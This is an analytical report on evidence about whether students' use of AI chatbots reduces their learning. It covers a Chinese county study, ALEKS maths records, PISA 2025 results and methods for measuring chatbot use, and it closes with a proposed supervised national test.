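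The size of the loss is hard to explain through homework alone. Students spent 2.2 to 2.8 fewer hours a week on homework, a drop of about a third, but that was only 5% to 6% of their total study time. If marks were proportional to study time, each lost hour would have to be worth nearly four times as much as an average one to produce a 20% fall. Strömberg and colleagues argue that homework teaches more per hour than most study because it is a form of retrieval practice, and that students who outsource it probably outsource classwork and learn less from lessons too. They also note that the fall is close to the 17% in the Turkish maths trial. But that trial tested students on problems almost identical to ones they had just practised, so a similar fall on exams in every subject is more surprising than reassuring.

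### Effects on classmates and on the whole county

Students who never used AI are a poor comparison group if their classmates' use affected them. Friends with more free time might have distracted them, or teachers might have written easier exams as scores fell. Strömberg and colleagues checked for easier exams using tests with the same questions for students across the county, and found a similar loss of 23%. Among students who never used AI, moving from a class with no AI users to one full of them was associated with a fall in scores of about 1%, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. These checks would miss a change that affected every class in the county at once, such as teachers everywhere setting less demanding homework.

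If 80% of students lost an average of 7% on the entrance exams, the county's average should have fallen by:

0.8 × 7% = 5.6%

Strömberg and colleagues calculate a 3.4% fall in monthly exam scores across all students in the two school years to June 2024, growing to 9.9% by June 2025. They got these figures by multiplying the estimated loss by the share of students using AI, not by observing a fall in the county's results.

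The published entrance-exam averages don't show whether scores fell over time. The paper reports the 2025 grade 9 average as 95.3, on a scale where 100 is the average for non-users in the same exam. About 78% of students used AI, and they scored 6.07% lower than the others, so the overall average was 100 − 0.78 × 6.07 ≈ 95.3. It would have been the same even if the whole county had improved since 2022.

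The education bureau could check by comparing the county's results with its neighbours', since everyone in the province takes the same exams. A fall of 5.6% is about a third of a standard deviation in students' average scores, which should be noticeable. But the fall would be visible in this comparison only if the neighbours' students used AI less, because otherwise their results would have fallen too.

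Strömberg and colleagues suggest why a large loss might have gone unnoticed. Most adopters had started recently, so the county's average had not yet fallen far. Teachers usually see a student's marks in only one subject, where a fall of 20% is not so unusual, occurring in about 4% of cases even among students who do not use AI. The students may not have connected a gradual decline with their chatbots.

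Nobody appears to have repeated the study elsewhere. Doing so would require linking records of individual students' AI use to their exam results, and few school systems have both.

### Is careful use harmless?

Strömberg and colleagues used the time students spent on homework to identify outsourcing, which means having a chatbot do the assignment. Students without AI almost always took at least 50 minutes, so the researchers classified AI users who finished faster as outsourcing. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% met this definition, and half finished in under 45 minutes, which the researchers called full outsourcing. These fast finishers scored high on homework, about as well as a chatbot would, and very low on exams.

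AI users who took 50 to 65 minutes scored about as well on exams as non-users who took as long. Many readers found this encouraging. Slashdot's *AI Boosted Homework Scores, Then Exam Scores Dropped* (2026) quotes *The Economist*'s conclusion that students learn more efficiently with AI only if they use it "intelligently". The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* concludes that AI "isn't harmful by default". In *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, Henkel (2026) reads the result as a sign that about one in five students used AI as a help rather than a substitute.

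Riley objects that controlling for study time erases the main finding, and that students who kept up their homework time gained nothing from AI. He is right about study time. Chatbots lowered scores at least partly by shortening homework, so comparing students with equal homework time leaves out that part of the harm. In the earlier formula for study time and learning per hour, this comparison measures only the effect on what students learn per hour.

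The comparison can mislead even as a measure of learning per hour, because using AI partly determines how long students spend on homework after adoption. Suppose Mei would spend 64 minutes on homework without a chatbot and score 100 on the exam. With one, she spends 55 minutes and scores 92. The non-users who spend 55 minutes are less diligent than Mei was without the chatbot, and they also average 92. Comparing her with them would show no effect, even though the chatbot lowered her score by eight points.

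Something like this probably happened in the county. Strömberg and colleagues defend the comparison by showing that AI users who took 50 to 65 minutes had been about average before they started using AI. But the non-users in that range were probably below average, because non-users took 64 minutes on average and those who took less time scored lower. If average students ended up scoring about the same as below-average ones, they had fallen behind somewhat. The paper's abstract, unlike its introduction, says that these users had small learning losses rather than none.

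The data don't fully support the claim in *AI's learning penalty is avoidable* (Miller, 2026) that students who spent as long on homework as they had before AI saw no drop in scores. The study compared AI users with other students who spent the same time on homework, not with the users' own earlier habits. Few users kept up the longest hours, and six months after taking up AI, no student in the study averaged more than 65 minutes.

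The same problem weakens Riley's claim that careful users gained nothing. Equal-time comparisons can hide a gain as well as a loss, depending on which students end up in each group. Recorded time is also a rough measure, because a student who opens an assignment, copies the answers in ten minutes and submits them after dinner looks like a careful worker.

Strömberg and colleagues warn against treating the link between homework time and exam scores as causal. Some students may have kept working because a parent was watching, in which case supervised homework might help others too. But if they kept working because they already knew how to learn with a chatbot, requiring everyone to spend an hour on each assignment might achieve little, since students who copy can wait out the hour before handing it in.

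## Can test records show an effect when nobody knows who used AI?

The Chinese study relied on students to say when they had started using AI, and some of their dates look wrong. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing questions instead of students. It used ten years of records from ALEKS, an American maths platform with more than four million students a year.

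Rismanchian and colleagues call ALEKS problems AI-susceptible if they are easy to hand to a chatbot. For example, a word problem about two taps filling a tank is all text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. On AI-resistant problems, students read a graph or draw one with on-screen tools, so they have nothing to paste. If students use chatbots for their maths, they should get faster at word problems but not at graph problems, and the difference should disappear when someone is watching.

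This is difference-in-differences again, with word problems as the exposed group and graph problems as the unexposed one. The regression is:

Y = δ + τ + β × S × t + error

Y is the average logarithm of the time students spent on a topic in one quarter of a year. Each topic has its own constant δ, because some topics always take longer. Each quarter has its own constant τ, which absorbs anything that affects all problems equally, such as a weaker intake of students. S is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and t counts the quarters since ChatGPT's release. So β is the extra change per quarter on word problems. For college students it was −0.0284, and after 11 quarters this adds up to a factor of

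e^(−0.0284 × 11) ≈ 0.73

or a fall of about 27% relative to graph problems.

### Less time on word problems

The estimates come from 3.2 million attempts at problems between 2015 and 2025.

| Level | Change in time on word problems after 11 quarters | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% (no clear change) | −9% to +7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −15% to −3% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37% to −25% |
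| College | −26.9% | −34% to −19% |

The pattern by age fits chatbot use, since older students do more of their maths alone. ALEKS had added no AI help of its own. Before ChatGPT, high-school and college students had been getting slightly slower on word problems relative to graph problems. If that trend would otherwise have continued, the true falls were larger, about 37% in high school and 36% in college.

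A fall of 27% could occur even if the typical student didn't hurry. In FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, Jill Barshay reports that the researchers think a minority who spend only seconds on each problem are pulling the average down. An average of logarithms is very sensitive to such students. If one attempt in eight dropped from four minutes to 20 seconds and the rest stayed the same, the measured fall would be about 27%.

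Rismanchian and colleagues compared supervised and unsupervised responses to the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide which maths course a new student can take. Some students take it at a test centre and others take it at home. Across 12.2 million responses, time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems without supervision. With supervision it did not change, with a margin of error of about 3% either way. If students had simply become quicker at word problems, they would have been quicker at the test centre too, so this is strong evidence that many of those at home were using AI.

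### Fewer correct answers under supervision

Finishing faster would do no harm if students still learned the maths, so Rismanchian and colleagues looked at how often students answered correctly in the supervised placement test. The software chooses most questions based on the student's earlier answers, which would distort a comparison over time. The researchers therefore used only the one question in 30 that it picks at random, which left 6,698 answers. Over the 11 quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems.

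Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A student who gets 80% of questions right has odds of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, or four right answers for every wrong one. If her odds fall by 25%, she gets three right for every wrong one, or 75% of questions. The odds ratio is the new odds divided by the old, here 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The drop in percentage points for a given odds ratio depends on the starting score. With the same ratio, a student who began at 50% would fall to about 43%, a drop of about 7 points instead of 5.

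In the unsupervised placement test, the same calculation gave an 85% rise in the odds of a correct answer. That would raise an 80% chance of a correct answer to about 88%.

### Did scores fall to 60%?

Barshay wrote that the share of word problems students answered correctly under supervision fell from about 80% to about 60%, which she described as a roughly 25% reduction in the odds. Whiteboard Advisors' *What We're Reading* (2026) repeated the two percentages, but they do not match the odds ratio.

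| Odds ratio | Odds, starting from 4 | Share correct, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 (smallest fall in the range of uncertainty) | 3.92 | just under 80% |
| 0.75 (best estimate) | 3.00 | 75% |
| 0.56 (largest fall in the range of uncertainty) | 2.24 | 69% |
| 0.375 (what a fall to 60% requires) | 1.50 | 60% |

A fall from 80% to 60% would cut the odds by 62.5%, far more than the largest fall in the paper's range. The paper's text doesn't mention 80% or 60%. Since 60 is 25% less than 80, someone may have applied the 25% cut to the share of correct answers instead of the odds.

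The numbers could also come from a chart in the paper's appendix, which Barshay's column reproduces. The chart shows yearly averages that weight every question equally, however few students answered it, so they can differ from the regression's estimate. But according to the paper, scores on graph problems in that chart are roughly flat. If scores on word problems had really dropped by 20 points while those on graph problems stayed level, the regression's estimate should have been much larger. The safer reading is that students who started at 80% would now be at about 75%.

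### Doubts about the lost knowledge

Even the fall to 75% is uncertain. The 6,698 answers cover 66 questions over 22 quarters, an average of fewer than five answers per question per quarter. Rismanchian and colleagues tested the result by shuffling the labels "susceptible" and "resistant" among the questions 1,000 times. The shuffled labels produced an effect at least as large as the original labels did 5.6% of the time, or 2.7% when the researchers shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty. When they modelled a single drop after ChatGPT's release instead of a steady decline, the odds fell by 18%, and the margin of error included no change.

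The evidence that the two types of question followed parallel trends before ChatGPT is also weaker than it appears. Rismanchian and colleagues report no effect on correct answers when they tested imaginary release dates in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. But the records of these answers begin in mid-2020, so they cannot show whether anything changed in 2018 or 2019.

Nobody observed whether any student used AI, and the homework and placement records come from different groups. Many of those taking the placement test may have learned their maths at high school without ALEKS. The result therefore does not show that a student who rushed through a problem on the platform later failed a similar one, or how long students had to remember the material.

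If placement-test students had outsourced one word problem in eight during their studies, and lost knowledge only of those, the overall five-point fall would require a 40-point fall on the outsourced ones. That is possible, particularly if skipping one topic makes the next harder, but it is a large fall. *Evidence of Students Resorting to GenAI*, an April 2026 conference abstract on ALEKS, points to a smaller loss. On the tenth of problems where students had sped up most, retention in later checks on the platform fell by just over 5%, and on the rest it changed by less than 0.5%. However, students might have used AI in some of those checks, which would hide part of the loss.

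Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could plausibly lower supervised scores while raising unsupervised ones. But the two changes could have different causes. Suppose new college students had become worse at reading. At the test centre, they would do worse on word problems but just as well as before on graph problems, while students at home could still raise their scores by asking a chatbot during the test. The rise at home is good evidence that students used AI during the test, but weaker evidence of why supervised scores fell.

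The design also measures only the effect on word problems relative to graph problems. If outsourcing made students 10 points worse at word problems and 5 points worse at graphs, because they had not learned the algebra behind either, the estimate would be a loss of 5 points. If chatbots helped or harmed all maths equally, the estimate would be zero.

Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there. Reporting that students learn less from its problems than they used to is awkward for the company, but less so if free chatbots are to blame. The researchers offer anonymised data on request, so people outside the company could repeat the analysis.

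### When resistant problems become easy to outsource

Graph problems were resistant because early chatbots could only read and write text. A student can now give a chatbot a screenshot of the graph, and a model that controls a web browser can draw the answer. Rismanchian and colleagues call the boundary between the two types "a moving target".

As this boundary moves, the method can fail unnoticed. Suppose word problems and graph problems both take five minutes without AI. At first, outsourcing cuts the average for word problems to four minutes, so the records show a 20% gap. Later, students outsource graph problems as well, and both averages fall to three and a half minutes. The gap disappears, and someone who looked only at the gap would conclude that students had stopped using AI. Testing current models on every problem each year would show which problems were still resistant to AI, but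 eventually there might be too few left for a comparison.

Assessments resist chatbot use for longer when they rely on supervision rather than the type of question, because students can't use even a better chatbot in a closed-book exam. Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, applied this idea to whole courses at the University of Michigan. They used course syllabuses to calculate how much of each final grade came from work that students could do unsupervised. They then compared grades before and after ChatGPT's release, using records for 138,386 students.

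If students were handing in AI's work, grades should have risen most in the courses with the most unsupervised work. The estimated rise was small, and whether it was clearly different from zero depended on how the researchers accounted for the pandemic, which had also changed exams and marking. They could rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on a four-point scale, which is less than half the step from B− to B. They report that similar studies at an Israeli university and a public university in Texas did find rises, but of about the same size.

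Instructors may have prevented a larger rise by moving back towards supervised exams, as many at Michigan did after the pandemic. These grades cannot show whether students learned less, because a course grade combines supervised and unsupervised marks, and a gain in one can hide a loss in the other.

### The gap between homework and exams

Looking at homework and exam marks separately is more informative, and schools already have both. Psychologists were doing this before chatbots existed. In *Fewer students are benefiting from doing their homework* (2020), Arnold Glass and Mengxue Kang compared students' performance on quizzes taken at home after each lecture with their performance on exam questions about the same fact or principle. The records covered 2,433 students in Glass's courses at Rutgers University over 11 years.

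Students should normally do better on the exam, since they have already seen the quiz answers and had time to study them. In 2008 only 14% did worse on the exam than on the quizzes, but by 2017, 55% did. In the last two years of the study, Glass and Kang also asked students how they did the quizzes. A Fordham Institute review reports that nearly 60% in 2017 said they looked up the answers, and that these students were far more likely to do worse on the exam. According to the university's announcement, *Rutgers study found relying on the internet for homework is hurting long-term retention*, students with this pattern scored half to a full letter grade lower on exams.

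Glass blamed smartphones for the trend, but the Fordham Institute points out that the survey had no question about whether students had used the internet or the textbook. The courses also changed in 2012, from learning and memory to human cognition, which could have affected the trend.

Copying may harm some kinds of learning more than others. MIT News describes an earlier study of an online physics homework system, in which students who copied algebra problems did two letter grades worse on similar problems in the final exam. Copying did not seem to lower their marks on conceptual questions.

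A school that started tracking this gap in 2022 might blame chatbots for a change that began more than a decade earlier. It would also need to look at both scores, because the same gap can arise in several ways. The numbers here are invented.

| Situation | Homework average | Exam average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| Chatbots improve homework, learning unchanged | 90 | 70 | 20 |
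| Chatbots improve homework, students learn less | 85 | 65 | 20 |
| No chatbots, harder exam | 75 | 55 | 20 |

The second row is realistic, since the proof tutor that Chen and colleagues tested raised homework scores without a clear change in exam scores. A widening gap between homework and exam scores is an easy-to-check sign that homework marks have become a less reliable measure of what students know. Only the exam average can show a loss of knowledge, and only if the exam stays equally hard.

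Schools can also check whether the students who do well on homework are still the ones who do well on exams. In *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, Topaz and Bahl (2026) examine a Brown University course where marks collapsed between the take-home midterm and the supervised final. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.06, compared with nearly 0.6 between supervised and unsupervised scores in two large pre-chatbot studies they cite. A harder final or exam nerves would lower marks but should leave much of the ranking intact. However, a final on largely different material could also destroy the ranking, so Topaz and Bahl conclude that the scores cannot prove that AI was responsible or show how many students used it.

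Wang, Xia and Ye (2025), in *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics*, used both measures in three courses at Wenzhou-Kean University in China. Homework gave some indication of exam performance in business calculus, but little or no indication in more advanced maths. Making students write out their homework by hand did not help, probably because they could copy full worked solutions from a chatbot. The study covered only two semesters, both with AI available, so it cannot show that homework was a better guide to exam performance before.

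Detailed records can show more about how students did their homework. In a programming course at Purdue University, the server saved a copy of each student's code whenever she tested it. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, scored these copies for signs of AI use, such as techniques the course had not taught or 30 new lines appearing within two minutes. The average score rose from about 1 in 2020 to 12 in 2026. Over the same period, the correlation between this score and students' marks on supervised exams fell from weakly positive (0.16) to strongly negative (−0.54).

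Part of that change is unavoidable, because the measure hardly varied between students in 2020 and so could not have correlated strongly with anything. The negative correlation in 2026 could mean that students who relied on AI learned less, or that students who were already struggling relied on it more. In the earlier years, struggling students would have done badly on the exam without any such sign in their homework.

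## What do surveys of AI use and international tests show?

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) covers far more students than the records of one maths platform or one university. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, runs the programme. Every few years, 15-year-olds take a supervised test in science, reading and maths and fill in a questionnaire about their lives. In 2025, about 760,000 students took part in 91 countries and regions, and the questionnaire asked about AI chatbots for the first time. The results came out in September 2026.

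PISA is an imperfect measure of factual knowledge. Schleicher (2026), in *Insights and Interpretations*, explains that it tests whether young people can use what they know, so a student who has forgotten many facts might still do well by reading a graph carefully. Students may also not try very hard, because the results don't count towards their grades.

OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of students in OECD countries used a chatbot at least weekly to help them learn. Only 14% had never or almost never used one for any of the four purposes in the questionnaire. That share was almost 40% in Japan and 4% in Viet Nam, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

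### Science scores by kind of use

Students who never or almost never used AI to draft texts for writing assignments averaged 509 points in science, compared with 481 for those who used it every day or almost every day. The Star says this 28-point gap remains after adjusting for socio-economic status.

The article equates the gap with a year and a half of teaching, based on the OECD's rule of thumb that students gain about 20 points a year. But the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that the yearly gain in science is about 14 points in the United States and 28 in Scotland, so the gap equals about two years of teaching in the United States and one in Scotland. It is safer to express the gap in standard deviations (SD). In the average OECD country, 258 points separate the 10th and 90th percentiles in science, which implies an SD of about 100 if scores follow a bell curve, so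 the gap is about 0.28 SD.

The pattern depends on what students used AI for, as OECD's *Student school life and beyond* describes.

| Purpose | Non-users compared with users | Highest-scoring users |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting texts for assignments | Non-users scored higher | Once a month to twice a week, by a small margin |
| Summarising assigned reading | Non-users scored higher | Once a month to twice a week |
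| Preliminary research on a new topic | Non-users scored higher | Once a month to twice a week |
| "To help me learn" | Level with weekly users, above daily and occasional users | Weekly |

For the three specific tasks, non-users scored about 20 points higher than users on average. The comparison for "to help me learn" takes family background into account. The Star reports instead that students who used AI weekly to help them learn outscored everyone else, including non-users. That may be true before adjusting for family background, since frequent users tend to come from better-off families.

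The OECD calls the relationship between AI use and test scores complex because it varies by purpose, frequency and country. In Canada, students who regularly drafted texts with AI scored 29 points lower in science than those who did not, and in New Zealand they scored 36 points lower. In Thailand and Macao they scored 24 and 21 points higher. The gap should not change direction if drafting with AI does similar damage everywhere. The kinds of student who use AI probably differ between countries.

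### How a gap can appear without any harm

The OECD did not find that AI had led to lower test scores, although Hong (2026) writes that it did in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*. The same article quotes the OECD's warning that the gaps in scores do not necessarily mean AI had a negative effect. Students who were already struggling may use AI more.

An invented example shows how easily this could produce the whole 28 points. Suppose there are two kinds of student, strong ones who average 530 and weak ones who average 450, and AI changes nobody's score. If 70% of those who never draft with AI are strong, but only 35% of those who do so daily, the averages are:

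Never: 0.70 × 530 + 0.30 × 450 = 506

Daily: 0.35 × 530 + 0.65 × 450 = 478

An earlier score for each student would help test this explanation. Strömberg and colleagues had such scores for the Chinese county, but PISA tests each student only once. Adjusting for family background is a poor substitute, because brothers with the same parents and the same number of books at home can perform very differently at school.

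The scores of occasional users are the best evidence that AI is not the whole explanation. Students who used it to help them learn twice a month or less scored below non-users, while weekly users did not. Such light use can hardly have reduced students' knowledge of science much, so the lower scores of occasional users probably reflect mostly other differences between them and non-users. Similar differences could explain part of the gap for daily users.

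Selection can also hide harm from AI use. Frequent users tend to come from better-off families, and daily users report more curiosity than other users. Students with either trait usually score higher, so without AI these students might have outscored non-users. The OECD adjusted the 28-point gap for family background, but its chapter does not mention adjusting for curiosity.

Among students who used AI daily, those whose teachers regularly asked them to judge AI-generated information scored 13 points higher than those whose teachers did not. These lessons may not be the cause, because better-off students get more of them. In a footnote, the OECD says that among students in general, the link between such tasks and science scores disappears after accounting for the background of students and their schools.

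### Scores were falling before ChatGPT

A second argument about PISA is that chatbots spread between the 2022 and 2025 tests, so a harmful effect might show up as a fall in average scores over those years. Scores fell in two of the three subjects.

| OECD average | Change, 2015 to 2025 | Change, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | −28 | −14 |
| Mathematics | −22 | −9 |
| Science | −7 | No clear change |

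Reading scores peaked in 2012, and maths scores began to drop sharply after 2018. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so something else must have started both declines. Reading scores fell by 25 points between 2018 and 2025, about 11 in the four years to 2022 and 14 in the three years after. The yearly fall grew from just under 3 points to nearly 5. Chatbots might have added to the existing decline, or the older causes might have grown stronger.

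The stable science average is evidence against a very large effect. If half of students used AI for tasks such as drafting and summarising, and each lost 20 points because of it, the average would have fallen by 10 points. It fell by about 3, which the OECD does not count as a clear change. For the effect to have been that large, something else would have had to raise the average by about 7 points in three years. Recovery from the pandemic could explain some of that rise. A loss of 2 or 3 points for the typical user would be too small to detect in these averages.

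Comparisons between countries also show no sign of a large loss. Schleicher charts AI use against science scores and finds that countries with more use tend to score lower, though use accounts for only 16% of the variation. He also lists nine countries and regions with earlier scores where more than 40% of students draft texts with AI at least weekly, including Türkiye, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. But their scores have risen since 2022, on average by about 13 points in science and 4 in reading, and none of the nine fell in reading by as much as the OECD average. In Japan, where AI use is unusually low, science scores fell by 9 points and reading scores by 13.

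This is not evidence that AI helped, because several of the nine started from low scores and were catching up for other reasons. But anyone who blames chatbots for the OECD's decline in reading has to explain why the decline was smaller or absent where students use them most.

The most suggestive evidence of harm is that reading scores fell more among better-off students. Between 2022 and 2025, they fell by 20 points among the most advantaged quarter of students and by 4 among the least advantaged quarter. The gap between the two groups was 88 points in 2018, and the OECD's figures imply that it grew to about 93 by 2022, then shrank to 77 by 2025. Since better-off students use AI more often, this is roughly the pattern we would expect if AI use harmed reading. We would also expect it if poorer students had lost more in the pandemic and later caught up.

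### Closures, phones and effort

The length of school closures, a rival explanation for the fall in reading scores, does not predict how countries' scores changed. Sweden did not close its schools in the first half of 2020, and its reading scores fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks and saw no significant change. The pandemic may still have affected scores through lasting changes in students' habits. In OECD countries, the share of fourth-grade pupils absent at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* warns against attributing the results to the pandemic because PISA is not designed to estimate its effect, and PISA is not designed to estimate the effect of chatbots either.

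Phones are a more plausible cause of the long decline than chatbots, because they spread while it was happening. The students tested in 2025 were born around 2009 and grew up with personal devices. Since 2022, the share who spend over an hour a day on social networks has risen by almost six percentage points, although total leisure time on devices has fallen slightly. Science and reading scores did not change more favorably in countries where more schools banned phones after 2022, but this is little evidence about the effect of phones at home, where the bans do not apply.

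Part of the decline may reflect less effort rather than less knowledge. Students reported trying less hard on the test in 2025 than in 2022 or 2018, and fast, wrong answers in reading nearly doubled to 9% between 2018 and 2025. Chatbots could have made students less patient, as Liu and colleagues suggested after their online experiments, but the rise in fast, wrong answers is measured from 2018, and we can't tell from PISA when most of it occurred.

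Much of the decline in reading scores also starts earlier in life. Schleicher compares PISA with PIRLS, a reading test for children aged about nine or ten, and reports that most of the falls in PISA reading came after earlier falls in PIRLS. Those children took PIRLS in 2016 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The latest PISA students were about seven and twelve in those years, so the PIRLS groups match them less closely.

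Students reported 1.4 hours of homework a day in 2025, about ten minutes (11%) less than in 2022, which fits the way chatbots might cause harm. AI users in the Chinese county also spent less time on homework. But the OECD does not say that AI caused the drop since 2022, and teachers may have set less homework.

### National tests and the next results

National tests so far provide little evidence about how chatbots affect students' knowledge. On the US National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of pupils, average reading scores fell by 2 points on a 500-point scale in both grade 4 and grade 8 between early 2022 and early 2024. Maths scores rose by 2 points in grade 4 and did not clearly change in grade 8. The 2024 test took place little more than a year after ChatGPT's release, and the averages combine pupils who used chatbots with those who did not.

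The OECD will publish results from PISA's new foreign-language assessment in April 2027 and the full results of its digital-learning assessment in May. The language results could be interesting because vocabulary is factual knowledge and chatbots can easily do translation homework. But the assessment is new, so there will be no scores from before ChatGPT to compare them with. PISA has moved from a three-year to a four-year cycle, according to K-12 Dive, so the next main test is due in 2029. By then there may be very few students who don't use chatbots, and those few may be unusual in other ways.

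### Ways of measuring chatbot use

All these comparisons depend on knowing who uses chatbots and what for. No method gives a complete answer.

| Method | Can researchers link it to a student's test score? | Does it cover every chatbot she uses? | Does it show what she asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Yes | Yes, if she remembers | Only in broad terms |
| Indirect question | No, only to group averages | Yes, if she remembers | Only for the activity in the question |
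| Account records | Yes, with permission | No | Not from usage counts alone |
| Donated chat logs | Yes | Only those she shares | Yes |
| Automatic classification of chats | Yes, if the records are linked | No | By category |

Surveys can easily ask students directly about their AI use, but the answers depend on the wording and the date. eSchool News' *AI for homework* (2026) reports a RAND survey in which the share of US students using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, so a survey from the start of that year would have been out of date by the end. *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* (Angelo, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teenagers and their parents, in which more than half of the teenagers used AI for schoolwork. But Pew did not ask whether they had chatbots write their essays or other assignments, according to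 The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). PISA's phrase "to help me learn" has a similar weakness, since a student might tick it whether she asks for a quiz or for the answers.

Students also forget, as the impossible start dates in the Chinese study suggest, and some may hide use that their school forbids. Others answer without reading the question, which can create a gap in scores between groups that report different levels of use. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, AI use is unrelated to science scores. 900 students answer honestly and average 500 points. The other 100 rush, average 400 points, and tick one of five frequencies at random, so 20 of them land in each group. If 380 honest students tick "never" and 80 tick "every day", the "never" group averages 495 and the "every day" group 480. The 15-point gap exists because careless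 students make up 5% of the "never" group and 20% of the smaller "every day" group.

Indirect questions give students less reason to lie. In a list experiment, researchers randomly give half the students a list of four harmless activities, such as studying with a friend, and ask how many they have done this month, but not which ones. The other half get the same list plus "handed in an essay that a chatbot wrote". If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1, the estimated share who handed in such an essay is 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3, or 30%. A student's answer reveals that she handed one in only if she says she has done all five activities.

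This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If the number of activities has a standard deviation of 1 in each half, a survey of 1,000 students gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question. Researchers also can't tell which students used the chatbot, so they can't compare each user's exam score with her earlier one.

Account records don't rely on students' memory, because the provider logs when a student opened the chatbot and how many messages she sent. But a student can use a school account for revision and a private one for essays she doesn't want her teachers to see. Maryland's records, for example, showed that few students opened the university's assistant, but not how many used ChatGPT. Account records also leave out shared accounts, use without logging in, and AI answers in search engines.

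Students can download their chat histories and donate them to researchers, who can then read their questions to the chatbot. Students who agree may have less to hide than those who refuse, and they can delete embarrassing chats first. Students who know in advance that they will share their histories may also behave better than usual.

OpenAI is building software with the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative to sort millions of chats, too many for researchers to read. The system, called the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, uses classifiers to find "learning moments" in de-identified chats and label features such as whether the student corrected an error. Graders then score whether the student achieved their aim and whether the chatbot taught well. Other graders look for changes in the same student's persistence, planning and motivation over time. Students also take established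 tests of memory, critical thinking and creativity inside ChatGPT, and schools can add exam results or attendance. Researchers are now testing the suite in Estonia.

Following the same student for months is an advantage over PISA. But the labels will contain errors, and even a fairly accurate classifier can give a badly wrong estimate of how common a behaviour is. Suppose students hand over an assignment in 10 of every 100 chats. A classifier that correctly flags nine of these and wrongly flags nine of the other 90 will flag 18 in total, nearly double the true number. If an update then halves the false alarms, the total will fall to about 14 even if students' behaviour hasn't changed.

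Even people sometimes disagree on the labels. For example, Contractor and Reyes revised their analysis and then counted far fewer Middlebury students as having the chatbot do the work. OpenAI says it intends to release the suite publicly, which would let outsiders check the labels against chats they have read themselves.

A larger problem, which better labels would not solve, is that much of learning happens away from the chat. Two students might each ask for an explanation of photosynthesis and read it. If one then writes down what she remembers and the other copies the explanation into her homework, their logs will look the same. The logs also don't show what either student knew beforehand or read in a textbook that evening.

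The suite measures recall, or how accurately students remember material from earlier chats. But students who answer at home could scroll up to the explanation or search for it in another tab, so the test is not necessarily unaided.

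## What would a credible way of monitoring a whole population look like?

A country that wanted to track the effect of chatbots on what students know would need its own supervised tests, because a recall quiz that students take at home inside ChatGPT cannot show what they know without it. Yearly tests in a random sample of schools could show whether students know more or less than they used to, but not whether chatbots were the reason. To find that out, the country would also need a lottery that led some students to use chatbots more, less or differently than others.

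None of the studies described so far does both, so the design below is a proposal with illustrative numbers. Several trials already use parts of it.

### A yearly test with secret questions

Schools that volunteer for AI research are probably unusual, perhaps because they have keen teachers or spare laptops. In their November review, Fesler and colleagues warn against generalising even the strongest findings broadly across American schools. A national statistics office could avoid this by choosing schools at random. Visiting staff would test about 50 students in each school, in a room without phones or computers. The office would not publish scores for individual schools, so teachers would have little reason to drill students for the test. Small rewards for correct answers would give students more reason to try than they have in PISA.

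About 300 schools would be enough to follow the national trend. If 15% of the variation in scores lies between schools, the margin of error for a change between two years would be about 0.07 SD, and smaller if the same schools took part both times.

The test would draw on a secret bank of, say, 600 questions about facts in the national curriculum. Each student would answer only 40, so a student who memorised them all and posted them online would reveal less than 7% of the bank. The office would still collect about 1,000 answers to every question each year. Students would have no access to a chatbot during the test, so the questions would not need to be hard to enter into one.

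Some of the questions should come from tests that students took before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Without them, the series would begin when most students already had chatbots. An old question is useful only if the test's owner never published it, a comparable sample answered it under similar conditions, and schools still teach the topic. Even then, a fall in scores since 2022 would include the effects of phones, the pandemic and other changes.

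The test should also cover material from earlier years to measure retention. A tenth-grader might answer some questions on this year's biology and others on what she learned in eighth grade. If students did as well as before on recent lessons but worse on old ones, they would probably be forgetting faster or revising less.

Every question would have a "don't know" option and ask how sure the student is. The wrong options would include common misconceptions, such as that summer is warmer because the Earth is closer to the Sun. Here are invented results for a question about the seasons:

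| Answer | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 60% |
| "Don't know" | 25% | 10% |
| Wrong and unsure | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong and at least 80% sure | 5% | 20% |

An ordinary exam would show no change, even though four times as many students now hold a false belief with confidence. To find out whether chatbots might be a source of such beliefs, researchers could ask the popular ones about the same facts each year and check whether students increasingly make the same mistakes. They would have to reword the questions first, since typing a secret question into a commercial chatbot reveals it to the developer. Matching mistakes would suggest, but not prove, that chatbots were a source, because students and chatbots can pick up the same error from the same websites.

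### The same students for several years

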